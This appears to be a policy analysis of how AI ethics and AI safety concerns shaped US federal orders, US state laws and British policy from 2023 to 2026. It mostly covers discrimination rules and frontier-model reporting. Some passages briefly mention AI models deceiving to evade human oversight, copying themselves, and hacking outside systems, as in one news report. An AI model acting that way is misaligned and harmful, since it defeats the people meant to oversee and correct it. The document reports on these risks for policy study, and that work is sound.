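Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has eight guiding principles. The first is that AI must be safe and secure, and the fourth is that AI policy must advance equity and civil rights.

The order's strictest rules concerned "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such threats, which were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and allowing "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. AI safety researchers had discussed their fear of the third for years,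 although the order never mentions extinction.

Developers of such models had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it had performed in safety tests. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had used that many at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen.

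Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. Running at full capacity, a cluster of that size could train a model at the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The government would therefore know who could train such a model, as well as who said they were doing so.

Another part of the order dealt with discrimination. It directed the attorney general to report on AI in sentencing, bail, parole and policing. It also directed the housing department to issue guidance on tenant-screening programs, and the labor department to issue guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring. The Justice Department published its report in December 2024. Ten years earlier, a previous attorney general had called for a study of risk scores like those COMPAS produces.

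Both communities influenced the text. The equity principle cites the Blueprint, which Suresh Venkatasubramanian had helped write. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped shape the reporting rules, which fits what its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had told his staff. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who had told the Senate about Michigan's benefits system, welcomed an order that covered both advanced models and systems already affecting people's rights.

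The order is good evidence for the coexistence claim, but it gave the two agendas different legal force. It required companies to report on their largest models, while on discrimination it mostly offered them guidance about laws that already applied to them. Even within safety testing, which the order defined to include the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", the results that developers initially had to report concerned biological weapons, software flaws, attempts to influence events, and models that copy themselves.

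The president's legal powers are a better explanation than the displacement claim for why AI safety got legal requirements and AI ethics got advice. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. No comparable law lets a president order every landlord to audit a screening program for racial bias. That would have taken an act of Congress like the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which had been failing to pass since before ChatGPT's release. The president did have direct authority over federal agencies. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, the order's entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, classes it as applying mainly to government.

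### "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting"

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies are run, used this authority in a March 2024 memo that sorted agencies' riskier uses of AI into two categories. A use was "rights-impacting" if the system's output was a main basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to government services. It was "safety-impacting" if the output could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or important national assets.

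For both categories, agencies had to assess the likely effects, test the system in realistic conditions, arrange an independent review, and monitor the system in use. For rights-impacting uses, they also had to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, consult the people affected, tell them when a decision went against them, and give them a way to appeal to a human. They had to let people opt out where practicable. An agency that had not done all this by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system, unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

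If the federal prison service used a program like COMPAS to decide who could be released early, the program would count as rights-impacting. The service would then have to test whether the program wrongly labelled more black prisoners than white ones as dangerous. The Florida and Wisconsin courts that used COMPAS would not have had to run this test, because the memo did not apply to states.

The term "safety-impacting" had little to do with the AI safety community. It covered programs that controlled a dam or steered a vehicle, but not the risk that a company's next model might help someone make a virus. The memo was mainly an achievement for AI ethics. It came five months after the order that set rules on dangerous models, and it made duties on discrimination stronger than they had ever been in federal AI policy. This is evidence against the claim that safety concerns displaced ethics concerns,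 at least under Biden.

### January 2025

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). The revocation ended both the compulsory reports on large models and the instructions on civil rights. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule the previous September but had not finished it. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a second order calling for a new action plan. It also required officials to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

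The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to revoke Biden's order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. If those ideas were the equity provisions, combining the two agendas may have hurt AI safety in a way that neither the displacement claim nor the obstruction claim describes. The reporting rules might have had a better chance of surviving in an order that covered only weapons and cyberattacks. This is only a guess, since many Republicans also objected to the reporting rules themselves.

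In April 2025 the budget office replaced its memo. The new memo merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and dropped the explicit duties to look for algorithmic discrimination and offer an opt-out. But a system could still be high-impact because of its effect on civil rights or on access to housing, credit or jobs. Agencies still had to test such systems, assess their effects, monitor them and offer an appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the systems.

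Also in April, Trump issued an order that doesn't mention AI but may have mattered more. It required agencies to stop relying, as far as possible, on disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects even if nobody intended them. Many complaints about algorithms depend on this doctrine, since a program has no intentions and its developers can usually say they didn't mean to discriminate. The Blueprint also relied on it by including the phrase "or impacts".

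Trump's campaign against diversity programmes and disparate impact explains these deletions much better than anything AI safety researchers did. The campaign was part of an older argument about race and sex in American law, and it covered schools, universities, the armed forces and federal contractors, most of which had nothing to do with AI.

### New meanings for "bias" and "safety"

In 2025, the administration mostly deleted language about fairness from federal AI policy and kept language about dangerous capabilities, though it often deleted the word "safety" too.

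The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 to study and test advanced models. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their models before and after release. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement. In the old version, NIST had asked for skills in "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". In the new one, it dropped all three phrases, which named the work of both the safety and ethics communities, and asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

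In June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but national security became the centre's main job. It would keep making voluntary testing agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological agents and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour. Researchers who had been testing models for their knowledge of pathogens could continue much the same work.

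The Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025 and directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. The framework refers to diversity in a passage that calls for diverse teams to manage AI risk. The instruction did not mention the framework's separate requirement that systems be fair, "with harmful bias managed", though an agency told to remove references to diversity might well be wary of that requirement too.

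The same plan adopted much of the AI safety research agenda. It stated that experts poorly understand the inner workings of advanced models, and proposed funding research to make models interpretable, controllable and robust. It called for CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, and for institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, which Biden's order had also promoted. The plan justified these measures on defence grounds. The military can't rely on a model that behaves unpredictably, whether or not that model might one day escape human control.

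On the day the plan was released, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. If an agency ends a contract because the company broke these terms, the company must pay to take the model out of service. The order's main example was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, America's founders and Vikings. The order also objected to ideas such as "unconscious bias" and "intersectionality". The 2018 facial analysis study *Gender Shades* uses the latter idea in its subtitle, which describes its results as "intersectional accuracy disparities".

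"Bias" stayed in federal policy, but the new order uses the word to mean that a chatbot leans left, rather than that a product works worse for some groups of people. The order imposes a binding duty about bias, which is more than Biden imposed on most companies, but it would not help a woman rejected by a biased hiring program.

### The 2026 order on frontier models

In 2026, the administration again took up the risks of dangerous AI models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that it had planned to sign an order in late May and had invited the heads of AI companies, but abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats the order as a reversal, since the government was now asking to assess frontier models before their release.

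Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order bars reading these provisions as authorising compulsory licences or permits.

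A test of abilities avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold because it would still cover a model that is good at hacking but was trained with little compute. But the test's threshold is classified, so nobody outside the government can check where it is set. The White House had also not published the framework for voluntary access as of 10 September, despite finalising it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

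The length of access suggests how much influence the companies had. A draft from May would have allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The government settled for 30 days, much closer to what those officials wanted.

The order is about hacking. It does not cover discrimination or civil rights, nor does it cover biological weapons or models that evade human control, both of which were in Biden's definition. A second directive told agencies to protect frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

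| Subject | Under Biden | Under Trump, by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Powerful models** | Compulsory reports above 10²⁶ operations | Voluntary access to models chosen by a classified cyber test |
| **Loss of human control** | Part of the definition of a covered model | Research funding proposed in the Action Plan, no duty |
| **Biological weapons** | Compulsory reports on tests, rules on buying DNA | Voluntary tests at CAISI, rules on buying DNA proposed again |
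| **Algorithmic discrimination** | Agencies must look for it and reduce it | No duty by that name, but effects on civil rights make a use "high-impact" |
| **"Bias"** | Unequal treatment of groups of people | Political slant in language models |
| **Testing body** | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

AI safety fared better than AI ethics in federal policy after 2025 because some of the dangers it studies also worry generals and intelligence agencies, while AI ethics had no such allies in the new administration. For safety concerns that those groups don't share, such as models that deceive their overseers, the federal government continued the research but dropped the requirements.

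### "Super Intelligence"

By September 2026, a series of failures had made AI risks hard to avoid as a subject. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems months after executives brushed aside internal warnings. Companies were warning Congress about national security. Trump responded on social media that the issue was a "hoax" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

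Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes those posts and reports a similar view from House Speaker Mike Johnson. Johnson thought the industry's talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated. He said companies could slow down if they wanted to, but the government could not impose a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China."

These remarks fit poorly with the displacement claim. If fear of extinction had displaced concern about discrimination in federal policy, the officials who removed the language of fairness should have taken extinction seriously. Trump's government removed most of that language while its leaders called the fear of extinction a hoax. The remarks fit the obstruction claim a little better, since some people in AI ethics had also called extinction talk hype. But Johnson's argument was about China, and he gave no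 sign of having taken it from them.

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the leading companies at the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". No court could enforce it, as was true of the promises companies had made three years earlier under the previous president. Basu reports that the accord provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". Vice-President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

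That day Trump also ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The order imposed no duty on developers, but it applied a word once associated with the people most afraid of AI to any AI program the government uses. Counting words in federal documents will therefore be misleading from now on.

Foreign policy has moved in a similar direction. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, with a channel for reporting incidents. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China emphasised keeping AI under human control in its account of the meeting. The two governments were discussing a subject that falls within AI safety, but they had not published any rules.

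### What a Democratic Congress might pass

Several bills would go further than the accord. One from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would require large developers to publish safety plans covering catastrophic risk, according to Roll Call. It would put the Commerce Department in charge, which Trahan preferred to leaving the matter "buried inside the national security apparatus". Another bipartisan bill would require a "kill switch" in powerful models. Senators were also negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Obernolte–Trahan bill and the Senate draft would both override some state laws, which had reduced support for the House bill among Democrats and AI safety advocates.

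None of these had enough support in September. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump can still veto any bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

Elections have shaped federal policy more than the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety has. One election brought in an administration that removed duties on both kinds of risk within hours, and another has made new duties possible again. But elections don't explain why a Democrat and a Republican who want to regulate AI now start with catastrophic risk, when the White House started with hiring and credit in 2022. Recent hacking incidents are one reason, and years of work by AI safety researchers may be another. If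 the new Congress passes a law on frontier models and leaves out discrimination to win Republican votes, that will be the kind of evidence for the displacement claim that has so far been missing at the federal level.

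## Which risks entered US state law

Congress has not passed a general AI law, so the states have written most of the binding AI rules that American companies face. Their best-known laws are of two kinds. Some are meant to stop software from discriminating when it helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. Others are meant to prevent disasters and apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

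| Law | Risk | Trigger | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New York City Local Law 144, 2021** | Race and sex bias in hiring | Software that largely decides who is hired or promoted | Yearly independent audit, made public | In force since 2023 |
| **Colorado SB 24-205, 2024** | Algorithmic discrimination | AI that is a substantial factor in decisions on jobs, housing, credit and similar matters | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Repealed before it took effect |
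| **Colorado SB 26-189, 2026** | Unfavourable automated decisions | Software that materially influences such decisions | Notice, correction of data, human review | Starts 1 January 2027, enforcement on hold |
| **California SB 1047, 2024** | Mass casualties, or damage of at least $500 million | Over 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown ability, outside audits | Vetoed |
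| **California SB 53, 2025** | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Over 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety plan, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act, 2025** | Disasters on a similar scale | Similar to SB 53 | Published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |

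### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144 requires employers to measure bias but not to reduce it. An independent auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group of applicants by dividing the group's success rate by that of the most successful group. If the software passes 40 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, the women's ratio is 24 ÷ 40, or 0.6. The auditor must also calculate ratios for combinations such as black women, the kind of comparison that made *Gender Shades* famous. The employer has to publish the results and tell candidates about the software, but the law does not require it to stop using the software, however low the ratios are.

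The law also lets employers decide whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring to be covered. Researchers from Cornell, Data & Society and Consumer Reports checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits on only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers that consider themselves exempt don't publish audits. In 2025 state auditors re-examined 32 companies that the city had reviewed and found at least 17 problems, where the city had found one.

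### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's legislature went much further, in only four weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required both the developers and the users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law would presume that a company using such a system had taken reasonable care if it ran a risk programme, assessed the system's effects, reviewed it every year and gave people a way to appeal, though the attorney general could still try to prove otherwise. A company that discovered discrimination had 90 days to report it.

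Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act in May 2024 but feared it would hamper the state's AI industry, HR Dive reported. He and technology companies pressed for changes from then on, but attempts to amend the act failed in the regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, the Colorado General Assembly took two days to pass *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), which delayed the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In March 2026 Polis proposed dropping the bias audits and the detailed plans for reducing risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

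Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, arguing that the act violated free speech by forcing developers to build the state's opinions about diversity into their products. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April, arguing that the act violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unequal effects they had never intended but allowed discrimination meant to increase diversity. This was the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

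No court ruled on either argument. StateScoop reported that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked for a pause because the legislature might replace the act. A magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April, and legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Polis signed it on 14 May, so the 2024 act never took effect in its two years as law.

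### What the rewrite removed

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) doesn't require anyone to look for or prevent algorithmic discrimination. It removed the earlier law's duty of care, risk programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

Suppose a landlord's screening program rejects black applicants twice as often as white ones with similar finances. Under the 2024 act, the landlord would have had to check for this every year and report it. Under the 2026 act, a rejected applicant gets a plain explanation of the program's role within 30 days, and can correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider. But the applicant learns only about their own case, and nobody has to compare the rejections, so the pattern may never be noticed.

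The applicant can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination laws, and the rewrite helps a little by dividing fault between the developer and the company using the program, and by cancelling contracts in which either makes the other pay for its own discrimination. But companies must offer human review only where it is "commercially reasonable", and many insurers and health-care organisations are largely exempt. Until 2030, most offenders get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, enough for two-fifths of one full-time post.

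The people who asked for these changes were not worried about extinction. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists no AI safety group among the witnesses at the main Senate hearing. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, a disability coalition and the state's technology association supported the rewrite. Data & Society, Consumer Reports and several labour groups wanted amendments, and nobody testified against the bill. Civil-rights groups may have preferred a weak law that would survive over a strong one under federal attack. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive".

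Colorado therefore gives little support to the displacement claim, because its duties on discrimination disappeared but no duties on catastrophic risk replaced them. The legislature's review of the session, by Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, mentions no bill on catastrophic risk. It describes new laws on children's use of chatbots and on AI in psychotherapy, so legislators were still willing to regulate some present harms. But they shelved three bills limiting police access to personal data, and Polis vetoed one on using surveillance data to set prices and wages.

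The argument has continued since the rewrite. In October the attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, called this too vague and asked for a grace period of at least a year. EPIC and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules. According to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the pause in enforcement also covers the new act and lasts until the court rules on a motion from xAI, which has until 28 days after the rules are final to file it.

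California's privacy regulator has separate rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027. Businesses must let people either opt out of such a decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A business need not offer either for software that only assesses applicants' ability to do a job, provided the software works and does not unlawfully discriminate. This exemption gives businesses some reason to check for bias, which Colorado's new act does not. But the California rules cover only software that makes decisions without meaningful human involvement, so they do not apply when a recruiter genuinely weighs the program's advice.

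### Who was for and against SB 1047

California's SB 1047 allows a test of the obstruction claim because the governor alone decided its fate. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a version of the bill (*SB 1047*, 2024) that covered models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Before training one, a developer would have to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. From 2028 it would also need a certificate from an outside auditor. Discrimination was not among the critical harms listed.

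The bill's three sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, which began by working on bail algorithms; and Economic Security California Action, which wanted to curb what its director, in a California State Senate press release, called Big Tech's "unchecked power". Labour organisations also supported the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, and the National Organization for Women urged the governor to sign it. The sponsors also played down the risk of extinction. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm told KQED that people could support the bill without finding Terminator scenarios plausible.

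More surprising support for SB 1047 came from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. She had as much reason as anyone in Sacramento to complain that catastrophic risk was crowding out discrimination, because she wrote AB 2930, the discrimination bill that died that summer. Yet she chaired the Assembly committee whose analysis called SB 1047's requirements "the bare minimum" and proposed amendments to strengthen the bill.

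Alex Hanna of DAIR, an AI ethics researcher, publicly criticised the bill, but no large civil-rights organisation seems to have led a campaign against it. The opponents the committee named were trade associations. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Anthropic and Musk cautiously supported the bill, while Google, Meta and OpenAI did not. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI suggested companies would leave the state, and that Nancy Pelosi joined other Democrats in Congress in objecting to the bill, which she called "well-intentioned but ill informed". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, probably the most influential academic opponent, argued mainly that the bill would hurt research and open models, rather than making an AI ethics argument about neglected harms.

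The bill passed both houses despite this criticism. The Senate vote was 32 to 1, and the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gives the Assembly vote as 41 to 9. The obstruction claim therefore holds only if AI ethics critics persuaded Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (*SB 1047 Veto Message*). He was concerned about smaller models and the burden on companies, and warned that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even a large model's basic functions. He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

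Like Hanna's argument, Newsom's point about high-risk settings supports rules based on how AI is used. But IBM had made the same case to the US Senate, and France, Germany and Italy had made it during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Newsom also wrote that his other AI bills followed principles of "accountability, fairness, and transparency", the three words in the name of the main AI ethics conference, but he cited no AI ethics researcher or group.

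The obstruction claim treats the charge that catastrophic risk is hype as the most damaging criticism, but Newsom rejected that charge. In his veto message, he wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve". The message is a public justification, so it may leave out what persuaded him. Still, he did not call the danger science fiction, though that could have given him a respectable excuse for the veto.

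Newsom's later decisions are better evidence of why he vetoed SB 1047 than his veto message is. A year to the day after that veto, he signed SB 53, which, like SB 1047, covers only the largest models, regardless of how people use them. Two weeks later, he vetoed SB 7, a use-based bill that would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. If he had rejected SB 1047 because he preferred to regulate uses, he would be expected to favor SB 7 over SB 53. The burden each bill placed on companies explains all three decisions more easily.

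### A lighter bill with much the same backers

Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, and the Secure AI Project, another AI safety group, replaced the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm as the third sponsor of SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, supporters of SB 53 included Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, and TechEquity Action. TechEquity had lobbied for AB 2930, a discrimination bill that had just failed, before backing SB 53's rules on catastrophic risk.

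The bill changed much more than the coalition did. SB 53 has no compulsory outside audits, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must report serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The law also protects employees who report dangers and limits fines to $1 million per violation. An expert group led by Li and two others had also advised the state, recommending more disclosure.

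The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the lighter bill, met less resistance than SB 1047. The Senate voted for it 37 to 0 and the Assembly 45 to 7. Anthropic endorsed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed SB 1047, said it would drop its opposition to SB 53 if legislators amended the bill. SB 1047's backers tried again by asking companies to do less, without first having to win over or silence critics from AI ethics, which suggests that those critics had not defeated SB 1047.

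New York followed the same course. In June 2025, the legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines and made the act resemble SB 53.

Lawmakers weakened laws on AI discrimination and laws on dangerous AI releases in a similar way. Colorado replaced a duty to prevent discrimination with a duty to tell people about automated decisions, and California and New York replaced bans on dangerous releases with duties to publish plans and report incidents. The two kinds of law have little in common apart from the companies they affect and the governors who had to sign them. This suggests that politics outside the AI ethics and AI safety communities explains the changes better than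 a contest between them does.

Six laws are enough to disprove the claim that states cannot regulate discrimination once they take up extinction, but too few to measure how often attention to one risk slows action on the other. They were also chosen here because they are famous, and famous laws have usually been contested. All six came from places where Democrats controlled the legislature or council. *Economic Competition, EU Regulation, and Executive Orders* (Weichert and Eldardiry, 2025) summarises research showing that Democratic state lawmakers are more likely than Republicans to vote for AI laws that protect consumers. A study of state committee reports covers far more bills and is a better guide to the general pattern.

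### The fight over a federal ban

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The ban threatened both kinds of law. It would have suspended New York City's hiring audits and Colorado's act, and it would have made SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which were still bills, unenforceable if enacted.

The AI ethics and AI safety communities both opposed the ten-year ban. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, testified against it to a House subcommittee, and EPIC campaigned against it. The Future of Life Institute and Encode also opposed it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in the *New York Times* that it was too blunt for a technology changing so fast. The two rival communities were now asking the same senators for the same vote, though more through parallel campaigns than a formal alliance.

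EPIC also counted 40 state attorneys general, hundreds of legislators and hundreds of public-interest organisations among the ban's opponents. Seventeen Republican governors objected as well. But Polis supported the ban, which would have spared him from having to amend his own state's act.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the decisive senator. She negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, then withdrew from the deal because she thought it would not protect children or her state's musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost.

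The two communities defended state laws at the same time despite their rivalry. This is weak evidence that their cooperation won the vote, because Republican senators had more reason to listen to Republican governors, and to Blackburn, than to AI Now or the Future of Life Institute. Defending state laws was also an easy cause to share, because neither community had to accept the other's view of which risk mattered most or give up anything in its own bills.

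Congress left a similar ban out of the annual defence bill that December, and Trump tried to achieve much of the same result by executive order. He set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court to block it or pressure a legislature into changing it. The order named Colorado's act as an example of a law that might force AI models to give false answers. A draft leaked in November had also criticised SB 53, but the final order did not mention it.

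The administration kept up its pressure after Colorado replaced its AI act with a narrower law. In July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a new federal proposal still cited the repealed act. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law But the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission did not think the rewrite went far enough.

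By December 2026 Congress had not overridden the states. Some AI safety advocates had become less supportive of the Obernolte–Trahan bill because it would override some state laws, but they may have been more concerned with protecting SB 53 and the RAISE Act than laws against discrimination. A bill that blocked only state laws on discrimination and kept those on catastrophic risk would be a harder test of the alliance.

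## Which risks entered British policy

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53. Since 2023, its governments have left existing regulators to deal with discrimination by AI and set up a well-funded institute to study the most powerful models. The institute is the largest gain for AI safety in British policy, but it can't order a company to do anything.

| Grade, as of December 2026 | Discrimination and fairness | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control |
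|---|---|---|
| **Binding duty** | General equality and data protection laws | None on developers of AI models |
| **Guidance or voluntary commitment** | Fairness principle in the 2023 white paper | Companies' promise to allow tests before release |
| **Public institution** | Existing regulators | AI Security Institute |

### Fairness without a statute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in March 2023, a week after the pause letter. It gave regulators five principles to apply: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Like the EU's 2019 guidelines, the principles mostly use the vocabulary of AI ethics. Under the fairness principle, AI systems should not undermine legal rights, "discriminate unfairly against individuals"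 or create unfair market outcomes.

Ministers wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology, and they illustrated this with a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job applicants. Under the new framework, the equality and data protection regulators might write joint guidance for such companies on detecting bias and letting applicants challenge decisions. But the framework created no new rights, so a rejected applicant would still have to find out what the software had done and rely on laws such as the Equality Act 2010.

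The UK government expected to require regulators to "have due regard" to the principles later, when Parliament had time. Even then, a regulator could consider the fairness principle and decide that its sector needed no action. The government also reserved the right to drop this requirement if the voluntary approach worked. It reported that industry strongly supported starting without legislation, while some regulators feared they had no legal basis for applying the principles.

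Existential risk appeared in a box about risk assessment, as an example of the "high impact but low probability" risks that a central unit would monitor. Ministers had already decided against giving the AI ethics principles legal force before the extinction statement, the frontier taskforce or the Bletchley summit. This timing is hard to reconcile with the claim that fear of extinction prevented a British law on AI ethics.

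The taskforce started with £100 million that summer, whereas the regulators who were supposed to apply the five principles got £10 million in February 2024 to prepare for AI. Britain already had an institution for AI ethics, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had published a long review of algorithmic bias in 2020. The government closed the centre's advisory board in September 2023, the same month the taskforce announced its own. The following February, it renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The timing fits the displacement claim but doesn't show that one body replaced the other.

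### The agenda at Bletchley

Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined AI safety broadly, as preventing harm of any kind, whether to one person or the whole world. But it limited the summit mainly to two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control.

Their reason was that others were already dealing with the other risks. They thought misinformation, bias and mass automation were "best addressed by the existing international processes", such as those at the OECD and the Council of Europe, and by national policies, which in Britain meant the white paper.

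Leaving bias to others was a sensible way to plan a two-day meeting for about 100 people, provided that somebody else really was dealing with it. The British organisers pointed to principles that nobody had to follow. The EU's drafters later gave a similar reason for taking discrimination off the Code of Practice's mandatory list, but they could point to binding duties elsewhere in European law.

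Four of the eight roundtables on the summit's first day were about risks. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), one covered misuse, another unpredictable leaps in capability, and a third loss of control. The fourth, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, covered the effects of frontier AI on society, including crime, elections and inequality.

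Participants at Schaake's table used the strongest language of the four groups, concluding that known frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Those at the table on loss of control were more cautious, agreeing that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially escape human control. They also thought there was too little evidence to rule this out, and that a pause in some kinds of development might be suitable.

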